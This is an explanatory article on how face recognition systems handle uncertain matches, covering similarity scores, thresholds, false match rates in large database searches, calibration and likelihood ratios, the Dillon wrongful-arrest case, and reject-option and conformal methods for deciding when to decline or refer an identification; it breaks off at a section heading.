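# How AI systems should act when uncertain about identifying a person

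## How does a machine decide who someone is?

Biometric recognition means identifying a person from a measurable trait of the body, such as the face, fingerprints, iris or voice. Many people use face recognition every day to unlock a phone or pass through an airport gate, and police use it to try to identify people caught on camera. Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues at Panoramic Research began work on face recognition in the mid-1960s, with a system that needed human experts to mark the features of each face. Since about 2014 developers have moved to deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs, and face recognition has become much more accurate. The leading algorithms of 2023 could search 12 million police mugshots and return the right entry 99.9% of the time.

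That figure holds for formal portraits of cooperative people who are in the database. Many real cases involve a blurred face, an old photograph, or a person who is not in the database. The evidence is then weak, and whoever runs the system must decide in advance whether it should give a name anyway, give none, pass the case to a human, or ask for other proof of identity.

### From photograph to score

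A face recognition algorithm has three parts, which the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls the detector, the feature extractor and the comparator. The detector finds a face in the picture, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels wide. The feature extractor, a neural network, turns that square into a list of numbers called the template. Developers don't choose what each number stands for. They train the network on many photographs of each of many people, adjusting it until it produces templates that are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. The comparator then measures the distance or angle between two templates and outputs a single number, the similarity score.

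A high score is evidence that two photographs show the same person, but it is not the probability that they do. Each developer picks its own scale, so some scores run from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 19,000. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a lecture from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the results of four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the firm Paravision gave 0.4118, which was a strong match because strangers reach that score on that algorithm less than once in two million comparisons. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failure because about one in 500 pairs of strangers score at least that high on it. A score therefore means little until someone has measured how often strangers reach it, and even then the chance that a particular match is right depends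 on other factors.

Two photos can get a low similarity score because they show different people, or because they show the same person, once in good light and once out of focus.

To turn a score into a decision, the system's owner sets a threshold, and a pair that scores above it counts as a match. Grother describes the threshold as the owner's means of implementing a policy. This is fair, since the right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which can't be determined from the properties of the algorithm.

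### Two tasks and their errors

Verification checks whether a person is who they claim to be by comparing them with one stored record. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's, and a passport gate compares the traveller with the photo in the passport. The system can wrongly accept an impostor (a false match) or wrongly reject the rightful holder (a false non-match). Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID, the face lock on its phones, at about one in a million, and warns that the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

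Identification begins without any claim. The system compares a probe image, the picture of the unknown person, with a whole reference database and ranks the records by score. The UK Home Office, in *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), describes this as the way police use the technology. Since the person may or may not have a record, testers run the two situations separately. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test by the UK's measurement institute, uses these definitions:

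- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the number of searches that return the right record, divided by the number of searches for people who are in the database.
- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the number of searches that return any record above the threshold, divided by the number of searches for people who are not in the database.

The sketch below uses invented figures to show how lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other. It covers 100 searches for people in the database and 100 for people who are not, and each mark stands for five searches. The score is for the person's own record if they are in the database, and for the most similar record if they are not.

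```
Score    Person absent     Person in database
 0.8                       ###
 0.7                       ######
 0.6     #                 #####
 0.5     ##                ###
 0.4     ###               ##
 0.3     #####             #
 0.2     ######
 0.1     ###
```

Suppose the owner puts the threshold between 0.4 and 0.5. The system finds 85 of the 100 people in the database (a TPIR of 85%) and gives a false name to 15 of the 100 absent people (an FPIR of 15%). Moving the threshold up one row cuts the false names to 5 but also cuts the correct finds to 70. Moving it down one row instead raises the correct finds to 95 but also raises the false names to 30. While the two columns overlap, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Better photographs or a better algorithm can reduce the overlap and sometimes remove it. With good photographs of 401 volunteers,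 the National Physical Laboratory found a range of thresholds that produced no errors of either kind. It also warned that the score ranges can move with image quality, so a threshold that works on such pictures may need resetting for others.

### Why the size of the database matters

A one-to-one check gives a stranger one chance of matching by accident. A search gives one chance for every record. Daugman, in *Statistical Demands of Identification versus Verification*, compares the two by taking a person who is not enrolled and asking how the probability of a false match changes between a single check and an exhaustive search. To come through a search of N records without a false match, the person has to fail to match N times in a row. If FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison, then

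FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the expected number of false matches is well below one, this is close to FMR multiplied by N. The table shows the formula's results for a false match rate of one in a million, the rate Apple gives for its phones.

| Records searched | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16.5% |
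| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 19,000,000 | 19 | practically certain |

The database in the fourth row is small by current standards. The UK's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office, and some databases elsewhere hold more than 70 billion images.

The last column assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one record doesn't change the chance of a false match with another. Wayman (1999) made the same assumption in *Error rate equations for the general biometric system* and called it "simplifying, but limiting". It fails in real databases, which often hold several photographs of one person, because a stranger who resembles one of them probably resembles the rest. False matches are then concentrated in fewer searches, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula predicts. The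 averages in the middle column don't depend on independence, but they do require that one in a million be the true average rate for the people and pictures in question. NIST (2022) described one search algorithm whose FPIR grows in proportion to the size of the database, as the formula predicts, and another whose FPIR does not.

An owner can hold the FPIR steady by raising the threshold as the database grows. By the same arithmetic, keeping it at 1% requires a false match rate of about one in 18 million per comparison for 180,000 records, and about one in 1.9 billion for 19 million. The National Academies compare this to looking for tall people: the tallest person in a sample of 10,000 is taller than the tallest in a sample of 1,000, but not by much, so the threshold needs to rise only a little. Iris recognition benefits most. *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database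 Searches*, by the designer of an iris system, explains that false matches become rarer so quickly as the threshold tightens that tiny changes are enough, and cites a deployment in the United Arab Emirates that makes 3 billion comparisons a day without a false match. Faces are harder, and every rise in the threshold loses some true matches.

The effect appears in measured scores as well as in formulas. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that searches for people who are not in the database produce higher scores than one-to-one comparisons of strangers, because a search keeps only the best of many scores. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) picked eight people from a collection of police mugshots and looked for the most similar other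 person in databases of three sizes. The average similarity of that best wrong candidate was 0.181 with 500 images, 0.249 with 5,000 and 0.406 with 24,000. With so few people, only the difference between the smallest and largest databases was statistically significant, but the direction agrees with earlier work on much larger samples. They add that the number of people in the database from the same demographic group as the person searched for matters most, since doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate and hardly affects searches for women.

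### A search that always returns someone

Many police searches run without a threshold to keep strangers out. Grother distinguishes "lights out" identification, in which the system decides by itself that a record is the right one, from investigation, in which the system's owner sets the threshold to zero and a person reviews the candidate list, which ranks the most similar records by score. One of Grother's slides shows a search with eight candidates, whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. In an investigation the reviewer sees all eight, whereas a threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first.

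Without a threshold, a search returns a full list of candidates whoever the person is. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) stress in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* that every search produces a top-ranked image, because some record must be the most similar even if none is the right one. If the person has no record, every candidate is a false positive, so the National Academies put the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of a system without a threshold at 100%. Ranking first means only that a record is more similar to the probe image than the others in the database, so a mugshot can rank first even if the resemblance is weak.

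Investigators accept this because a threshold would throw away weak true matches. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph that NIST ran against 12 million others. Nearly every algorithm failed, but one ranked the right person 16th and another ranked them 42nd. Such results are valuable to an investigator with no other lead, but even on the better list, 15 strangers ranked above the right person, and an investigator would have to rule them out.

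### Where the doubt comes from

Blur, shadow, low resolution or a turned head removes information that the template needs, so the right record's score falls into the range of strangers' scores. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) set a threshold on good mugshots and then degraded the probe images. With the worst images, in which the eyes were about five pixels apart, the system accepted fewer than 2% of enrolled people as being in the database. Poor images can also raise strangers' scores. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against someone else's, and Pangelinan and colleagues cite systems that are almost perfectly accurate on good images but have an FPIR above 20% on poor ones.

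Faces also change. NIST (2019) attributed most remaining errors to long-term ageing, injury and poor image quality. It reported that for at least 5% of images, the correct record often ranked first but scored too low to be distinguished from a false match, so a person had to decide. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but Grother (2026) still lists long-term ageing, injury, children and very poor images as remaining problems.

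A sharper photograph does not remove the resemblance between relatives at the resolution these algorithms use. When NIST placed one sister's picture among those of 12 million unrelated people and searched with the other's, every algorithm returned the sister first. A strict enough threshold could have rejected her, but it would not reliably reject an identical twin, and about 0.7% of Americans are identical twins. Some apparent lookalikes are correct matches to the same person, who has two records under different names because of a clerical error.

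The National Academies regard searches for people who are not in the database as the main source of false matches. Most visitors to a casino are not on its list of known cheats, and an investigator with a security camera image usually cannot know whether the police have ever photographed the person in it. Face recognition algorithms cannot yet rule out people who are absent from a database without missing more of the people who are in it.

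Finally, the system may produce no score because the camera fails to capture a face or the algorithm cannot extract usable features from the picture. The National Physical Laboratory treats these cases as searches that returned no candidate. Such a failure therefore counts as a miss if the person has a record and as a correct result if they have none, although the system obtained no usable information about the person in either case.

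### Four responses

When one of these doubts arises, a system can still decide, acting on the score by itself, as a phone does when it unlocks. It can also abstain, giving no identity because the evidence is too weak. Abstaining is different from finding that the person is someone else or is not in the database, but a single threshold doesn't separate these cases, because a stranger and a badly lit customer both score below it. A separate check on image quality can help tell them apart.

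The system can also defer to a human reviewer, usually passing along the candidate list, or ask for other proof, such as a new photograph, a passport, a PIN or a different biometric. Some systems already ask for a new photograph when quality-control software detects a bad one, prompting the person to face the camera or take off a scarf.

The setting limits what can be done about an uncertain match. A traveller at a gate can try again or show the passport to an officer. A police officer who photographs someone in the street can take a second picture if the first is blurred. An investigator working from last week's security footage has nobody to ask and, if the score is too weak to decide on, can only abstain or pass the candidates to a reviewer.

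## How likely is a match to be right?

In 2024 a Florida police officer applied for a warrant to arrest Robert Dillon, writing that pictures from a restaurant's security camera had "revealed a 93% match on facial features". Dillon sued after prosecutors dropped the charges, and his complaint quotes the application (ACLU of Florida, *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint*, 2026). The 93 was a similarity score, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

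A similarity score measures how alike two images are, not how likely they are to show the same person. Even a perfect measure of likeness would not give the chance that a match is right, which also depends on how likely the person being searched for was to be in the database before anyone ran the search. Dillon's score therefore did not mean that he was 93% likely to be the man in the pictures, though most people would take it that way.

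### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Forensic scientists express the weight of a score as a likelihood ratio (LR):

LR = probability of this score if the images show one person ÷ probability of this score if they show two people

An LR of 1,000 should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show the same person, writes Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, a study from the Netherlands Forensic Institute. It does not mean that the images are 1,000 times more likely to show one person than two. To get from the first statement to the second, one needs Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

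odds after seeing the score = LR × odds before seeing it

Suppose a system has a TPIR of 90% and an FPIR of 1%. A returned candidate then has an LR of 90 (90% divided by 1%). The table shows what happens in 20,000 searches, depending on how many of the people searched for are in the database.

| Share in the database | Right candidates | False candidates | Chance that a returned candidate is right |
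|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 5% | 900 | 190 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 199 | 31% |

Every row uses the same software and threshold. The example also assumes that a search for someone in the database never returns a different person. Any such errors would lower the figures in the last column.

Without a minimum score, every search returns a candidate, so getting one is not evidence of a match. Suppose 5% of the people searched for are in the database, and the right record ranks first in 90% of the searches for them. The top candidate is then right in only 4.5% of all searches. An investigator has to rely on how high the candidate scored.

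An LR from a one-to-one comparison is also easy to misuse after a search. If a database holds a million people and there is an even chance that the person is among them, each record has a one in two million chance of being the right one before the search. An LR of 1,000 raises that to only about one in 2,000, since up to 1,000 strangers in the database could score that high. The FPIR avoids this problem because it already counts false matches across the whole database.

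Investigators rarely know the prior odds, but other evidence can change them a lot. The restaurant's manager described the suspect as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, which made it less likely that he was the suspect. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, warn that very small prior odds can outweigh even a large LR, much as a very strong alibi can outweigh strong forensic evidence.

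### Turning scores into probabilities

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the image pairs it rates as 80% likely to match, about 80% should show the same person. To calibrate a system, its owner collects pairs of images already known to show the same person or different people, then works out how often pairs with a given score show the same person.

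Logistic calibration fits an S-shaped curve to these pairs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Here s is the score, and the fitting procedure chooses a and b. With invented values of a = 20 and b = −10, a score of 0.93 gives a probability of 99.98%. Changing b to −18 lowers that probability to 65%. Binning, which needs no curve, sorts the pairs into ranges of scores and uses the share of same-person pairs in each range as the probability. This works well only if every range holds many pairs.

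Either way, the probability includes a prior from the calibration set. If half of the calibration pairs show the same person, the curve gives the right probability only where the prior chance is also a half. Dividing the fitted odds by the odds in the calibration set removes this prior and leaves the LR. Geradts also put upper and lower bounds on the LR so that the curve could not produce extreme values from score ranges with little data.

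To check a calibration, testers use fresh pairs. They group them by stated probability and plot each group's average against the share that really were the same person. In this plot, called a reliability diagram, a well-calibrated system lies on the diagonal. These invented figures describe a system that is overconfident at the top:

| Pairs | Average stated probability | Share that were the same person | Gap |
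|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
| 300 | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 200 | 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of pairs, is 7 points here. That average hides a 15-point gap among the most confident matches, the ones police are most likely to act on.

Forensic laboratories usually check LRs with a measure called Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

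It penalises a system heavily for a large LR that points the wrong way. A perfect system scores 0, and a useless one that always reports an LR of 1 scores 1.

A single curve gives every pair with the same similarity the same chance of being a match. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, point out that the actual chance can differ depending on what kind of faces the pairs show. Their method therefore uses the midpoint of the two templates as well as the score for calibration. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, two versions of the method each accepted more true pairs than the plain score in five of nine tests, but a version built on a small neural network accepted fewer in all nine.

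### Why good photographs mislead about bad ones

A calibration curve reflects the images used to build it. Two passport photographs of the same person nearly always score high, so a low score is strong evidence that the photographs show different people. CCTV stills can lower the scores of true pairs, and a curve built on passport photographs then overstates the evidence that the images show different people. They can also raise strangers' scores, which makes the curve overstate the evidence for a match. In *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality*, Dutta (2015) found that features taken from similarity scores alone became unstable as image quality varied, so he predicted accuracy from image quality instead.

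Geradts tested face recognition on pictures of 4,991 artificial people, some degraded to resemble CCTV stills and video. With thresholds set to allow one false match per 1,000 comparisons in each condition, a commercial system used in forensic work missed 13% of true pairs in good everyday pictures, 17% in CCTV stills and 44% in video. Artificial faces vary less than real ones, so these rates may not carry over to casework. Adding image quality to the calibration improved another system's Cllr on video from 0.44 to 0.26, but a single calibration still overstated the evidence for some ethnic groups and understated it for others.

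Laboratories seldom have enough real CCTV footage of known people to calibrate on, so Geradts calibrated on the artificial stills and tested the result on real surveillance pictures of 130 people. It did almost as well as calibration on the real pictures, with a Cllr of 0.020 against 0.018, but only after a correction that compared each questioned face with 600 artificial strangers to see how high strangers tended to score against that picture. Without the correction, the LRs were too cautious. A variant that used only the 100 most similar strangers was unsafe, because it gave 4–7% of different-person pairs an LR above 1. Geradts chose the successful combination after comparing several and says it needs confirmation on other footage.

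Sharpening a picture with AI before running face recognition can increase errors, as a 2024 study by Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues found with one image-enhancement tool (cited in Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*, 2026). In the same study, selecting and pairing video frames by quality and pose improved the likelihood ratios.

### How sure is the system about this particular pair?

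Calibration on the score alone gives every pair with the same score the same probability, whether a low score comes from a poor photograph or from a different person. *Inducing Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Face Recognition* (Xie, Byrne and Zisserman, 2020) describes a small network that rates how recognisable a single image is. It was trained on the assumption that when two photographs of one person get a low score, the worse photograph is the cause. Discarding the 10% of pairs with the lowest ratings raised the share of true pairs that one system accepted, at a false match rate of one in a million, from 20% to 51%. Human grades can be useful too. In *Prioritising quality*, a study of forensic facial comparison, the worst grade on a six-point scale corresponded closely to incorrect matches.

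A second approach stores the uncertainty in the template, which holds a best estimate of each number and a spread around it. The spread is wide for a blurred face. Comparing two templates takes both spreads into account. *ScaleFace* (Kail, Fedyanin and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that needs less computation and adds just one number per image, which scales the similarity up or down.

Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, separated two quantities that are easy to confuse. Score uncertainty is how much the score might vary. To estimate it, they ran each image through the network 100 times with random parts switched off, measured how much each number in the template moved, and worked out the effect on the score:

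score uncertainty = √(Σ yᵢ²·Δxᵢ² + Σ xᵢ²·Δyᵢ²)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the numbers in the two templates, and Δ is the spread of each. Decision confidence is how certain the match or non-match decision is, so it also depends on the threshold. An uncertain score may still support a confident decision if it is far from the threshold, while a fairly certain score just above the threshold may not.

Discarding the most uncertain pairs reduced errors for all three recognition models on both collections of photographs. Decision confidence was slightly better than distance from the threshold on one collection and clearly better on the other, which had more pictures of mixed quality. However, a plain image quality score sometimes did better than score uncertainty. The tests checked only whether the least reliable pairs ranked last, not whether a confidence of 0.9 meant being right 90% of the time. Decision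 confidence therefore needs calibrating, just as a similarity score does.

Work in 2025 and 2026 has applied these ideas to later steps between image and decision. *DenseFace* (2026) compares uncertain templates by how likely they are to belong to the same person, instead of by the usual similarity measure. In voice recognition, *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) uses the uncertainty in scoring, normalisation and calibration. The gain was modest, with the overlap between the scores of same-speaker and different-speaker pairs falling from 0.037 to 0.034 on one test.

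*Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling* (2026) reports that, on recordings unlike the training data, using uncertainty estimates lowered the overall error rate but usually worsened a measure that weights the two kinds of error by how harmful each is. The estimates were also less reliable on these recordings, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to flag unfamiliar cases.

Other researchers have tried to add a statistical guarantee, which random switching-off and learned spreads don't provide. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* (2026) adds a separate risk-control step for this purpose. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes a method that returns a set of names that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. The set can include a "joker" for someone not seen before. On celebrity photographs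 with a target of 80%, the improved version of the method came close to that rate. Such guarantees are averages over cases like those used for calibration, so they don't give the chance that a particular CCTV match is right.

### What to tell courts and officers

Forensic face examiners have been moving away from declaring "a match". Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink report that the European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI) and the international standard ISO 21043 strongly recommend the likelihood ratio (LR) instead. Software can calculate an LR by calibrating its scores. Human examiners, who compare features such as the nose, ears and scars, usually state their conclusion in a phrase such as "strong support for same person". Some scales tie each phrase to a range of LRs.

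Aggadi and colleagues checked whether the phrases examiners use fit the evidence. They took examiners' answers from one large study and several proficiency tests, and used a statistical model to place each pair of faces on a single scale of support. They then computed a likelihood ratio (LR) for each point on the scale, which is how much more often same-person pairs landed there than different-person pairs. In the ENFSI tests, the highest LR was about 50, and 93% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher one for that pair. The highest LR in any of the tests was 506, but on one professional scale "strong support" means an LR of 1,000 to 10,000.

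Aggadi and Busey had earlier applied the same model to firearms examiners. A critic of that study objected that answers pooled from many examiners may not represent any one of them. Aggadi and Busey replied that they were testing the scales, not producing LRs for individual cases. Some of the face tests used deliberately hard pairs, so LRs might be higher in easier casework. Even so, the mismatch appears across several tests and is large enough to cast doubt on the scales.

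Police officers usually see a less refined result. Each agency's settings determine whether a candidate list shows scores, and whether they appear as percentages or as bare numbers such as 535, according to an affidavit from NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. The US Department of Justice recommends training staff to interpret the scores a system displays. Dillon argues in the complaint that a precise-looking number gives a false impression of scientific certainty, and that an officer has no way to tell what 93% means. The complaint also alleges that the officer who ran the search did not pass on the number of candidates it returned, the other candidates' scores or the poor quality of the picture.

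Hiding the score would remove the false precision but make a weak candidate look the same as a strong one. Training can teach an officer that a score of 93% is not a probability, but it can't supply the right figure if nobody has measured it. Describing the match in words has the problem that Aggadi and colleagues found. The most defensible number would be how often a search of that database, with pictures of that quality, gives a stranger a score at least as high. An agency could measure this by searching for people it knows are not in the database, and could report the result without guessing the prior odds.

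## When should the system decline to give a name?

A phone could reasonably unlock when there is a 97% chance that two images show the same person. At the same probability, a police force might want somebody to examine the pictures first, because a false match does far more harm in police work. Researchers use the term selective prediction for systems that answer only when they are sure enough, and the basic rule for this method is more than 50 years old.

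### Weighing the costs

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) works out when a pattern recognition system should refuse to answer. In the simplest version, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and some amount c in between for a refusal. The system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below c and refuse otherwise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where a system with two possible answers should choose one only if it is more than 80% likely. The system would answer at either 88% or 96%, so its probabilities need to be accurate only around the cut-off.

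Identity checks need a slightly longer rule because their two mistakes rarely do equal harm. Let p be the chance that two images show one person. Suppose that a false match costs 100, a false non-match costs 5 and sending the pair to a reviewer costs 1. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

- 100 × (1 − p) for accepting the match
- 5 × p for rejecting it
- 1 for referring it

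Accepting has a lower expected loss than referring when 100 × (1 − p) is less than 1, that is, when p is above 0.99. Rejecting has a lower expected loss than referring when 5 × p is less than 1, that is, when p is below 0.2. The system should refer cases where p is between 0.2 and 0.99.

| p | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of referring | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90 | 0.50 | 1 | Reject |
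| 0.50 | 50 | 2.50 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Refer |
| 0.995 | 0.50 | 4.98 | 1 | Accept |

With these losses, a review is most useful when the probability that a pair matches is about 0.95, rather than 0.5, because accepting and rejecting both have a high expected loss at that point.

Without a reviewer, the system should accept a match when the expected loss from accepting, 100 × (1 − p), is less than the expected loss from rejecting, 5 × p. This happens when p is above 100/105, or about 0.95. At that threshold, either decision has an expected loss of about 4.8, and at any other p the better decision has a smaller one. A review with a loss above 4.8 is therefore never worthwhile, and the rule becomes that single threshold. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the general condition. If a false match has a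 loss of F and a false non-match a loss of N, a review is worthwhile only if its loss is less than F × N / (F + N). The same calculation applies to any other fallback with a fixed loss, such as taking a new photograph or checking a passport.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the refusal rate. If a name right at the cut-off has a 20% chance of being wrong, a slightly stricter cut-off that adds 1,000 refusals prevents about 200 errors. The system's owner can therefore estimate the number of errors without knowing anyone's true identity, if the probabilities are correct.

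Chow's rule depends on accurate probability estimates. If the pairs that a system rates at 0.995 match only 95% of the time, the average loss from accepting one is 5 instead of 0.50. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate cut-off for each class, which worked better on satellite and aerial images.

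### Setting a target instead

The burden of a review can be hard to compare with the harm of an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that the two may be measured in different units, such as a reviewer's minutes and a traveller's missed flight. An owner can avoid the comparison by setting a target. One common target is the lowest error at a fixed coverage, the share of cases the system decides by itself. The other is the highest coverage at a fixed selective error, the error rate among those decided cases.

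The figures below are invented. They describe 1,000 cases sorted by the system's confidence.

| Confidence | Cases | Errors if decided | Coverage down to this row | Selective error down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 600 | 3 | 60% | 0.5% |
| High | 200 | 4 | 80% | 0.9% |
| Medium | 100 | 10 | 90% | 1.9% |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 100% | 4.7% |

If the reviewers have time for only 10% of the cases, the system must decide the other 90%, and its error rate will be at least 1.9%. If the owner instead requires an error rate of at most 1%, the system can decide the top two groups.

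Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed review cost, an error limit and a coverage target all lead to the same kind of rule. The system ranks cases by the expected loss from deciding them and decides every case below a cut-off. At the cut-off, it may have to choose at random which cases to decide. In the example, an error limit of 1% lets the system decide 11 of the 100 medium cases. Only the ranking has to be right, so the score need not be a true probability.

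The 11 extra cases show a weakness of setting a limit on the average error rate. The system has a 10% chance of being wrong on each one, and it decides them only because the 800 easier cases keep the average down. Chow's rule with a fixed risk threshold avoids this because it compares each case's own risk with the threshold.

### Methods that promise an error rate

A cut-off that works on one batch of cases can do worse on the next. Conformal prediction methods allow for this and are designed to achieve a success rate chosen in advance. The system's owner collects calibration cases with known answers and gives each a misfit score, which measures how badly the true answer fits. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new pair, the system scores both possible answers, "same person" and "different people", and keeps any that score no higher than the cut-off.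 It gives an answer if exactly one remains, and refers the pair if both or neither do.

The guarantee holds for any recognition algorithm, even a poor one, which just leaves more pairs undecided. But it requires exchangeability, meaning the new case must be like another random draw from the pool that supplied the calibration cases. Calibrating on passport photographs and then searching with CCTV stills breaks this assumption.

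Even when the assumption holds, the promise is an average over all cases and can fail for rare ones. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested software that checks a passport photograph against 14 requirements, then accepts it, rejects it or asks for a retake. On artificial faces, the answers the method kept included the right one about 90% of the time overall, as promised, but only 37% of the time for photographs with colours flattened into bands. Calibrating separately on faulty and acceptable photographs brought the average for every fault to between 89% and 92%.

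The separately calibrated conformal method was still not the best one to use. A rule like Chow's, tuned to send about 10% of the checks to a retake, wrongly flagged 2.7% of acceptable results, against 3.9% for the conformal method at a similar retake rate. Both wrongly passed 3.9% of faults. Guarantees for single checks also don't extend to all the checks on a photograph together. All 14 answers were covered at once for only 27% of photographs, and raising that to about 91% meant retaking at least 96% of them.

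Even if a system's sets of possible answers contain the right one 90% of the time, fewer than 90% of its decisions may be right. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) describes a method for controlling selective error, which is the error rate among the cases the system decides. The method picks the lowest confidence threshold that keeps this rate under a chosen limit. A stricter threshold can raise the rate, which makes the proof harder. If ten decided cases include one error and the stricter threshold removes a correct case, the rate goes from 10% to 11%. The proof bounds how much a single calibration case can affect the result.

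*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one setting to choose which cases to answer and another to choose how many possible answers to return. It again assumes exchangeable calibration data. An error limit is of little use if the system rarely answers, so *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives one guarantee that covers the error on accepted cases, the share of cases accepted and the overall benefit after subtracting a penalty for deferring.

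False match rates are also harder to measure reliably because the pairs used to measure them overlap. A thousand people make 499,500 pairs of different people, but each person appears in 999 of them, so someone who looks like many others raises many scores at once. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, found that the usual method, which treats the pairs as independent, can produce up to 2.87 times the intended rate of false matches.

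Khazem's alternative adds the two new images to the calibration set and ranks their score among the scores of all the pairs. With 1,000 calibration people, this gives 501,501 pairs. To keep false matches to one in 100,000, the system accepts the new pair only if it ranks in the top five. Someone who resembles many people also scores highly against the calibration people, which pushes the new pair down the ranking.

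The method assumes that the new people come from the same population as the calibration people and were photographed in the same way. When Khazem calibrated on some categories of products and tested on others, the false match rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the promised level. The tests used birds, cars, clothes, landmarks and other objects, but no faces. The promised rate is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a particular system can have a higher rate even when the assumption holds.

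### People who are not in the database

A search can name someone who has no record, miss someone who has one, or give an enrolled person somebody else's name. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) counts the last error separately. The cost rule also applies to searches. Let p₁ be the chance that the top candidate is right and p₀ the chance that the person has no record. With the same costs as before, naming the top candidate has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − p₁), and giving no name has an expected cost of 5 × (1 − p₀).

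Suppose the top two candidates are twins, with chances of 50% and 45%, and there is a 5% chance that the person has no record. Naming the first twin has an expected loss of 50, compared with 4.75 for giving no name and 1 for a review, so the system should refer the case for review. If there is instead one weak candidate with a 10% chance and a 90% chance of no record, the expected loss of giving no name is only 0.50, so the system should give no name. Statisticians call the doubt between the twins ambiguity, and Hu contrasts it with cases that are far from every known class. A simple score threshold catches only the distant cases, because both twins would pass it.

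Estimating p₀ is the difficult part. Bhatta and colleagues used the other photographs of the top candidate. If the candidate is the person searched for, those photographs should rank high too, whereas a lookalike may have one photograph that happens to resemble the probe image while the rest rank much lower. In follow-up work, Pangelinan and colleagues found that this agreement predicts whether someone is enrolled more accurately than a score threshold does. The method doesn't work for people with only one photograph on file.

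Ordinary conformal methods assume that the right name is on file. If half the people who turn up are new, a method designed to include the right name 90% of the time can do so at most half the time. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* describes how to decide when to add a "joker", a label that stands for anyone not on file. One version uses the number of people seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next person is to be new. If 400 of 2,000 photographs show someone who appears only once, the chance is about 20%. This method suits a building that logs its visitors but not a police search, because people filmed by CCTV are not a random draw from those with mugshots.

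When a system is less sure, it can return a longer list of possible matches instead of declining to give a name. *A Step Forward Towards Trustworthy Risk-Aware Facial Retrieval (RA-FR)* sets the length so that the list leaves out the true match at most 5% of the time. This took about 10 images per search for faces from films and about 226 for surveillance pictures that had first been restored with AI. Restoration barely helped, since the figure without it was 227. A list of 226 pictures doesn't help a reviewer much, and the 5% limit applies only to people who have a record.

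### Pictures too poor to compare

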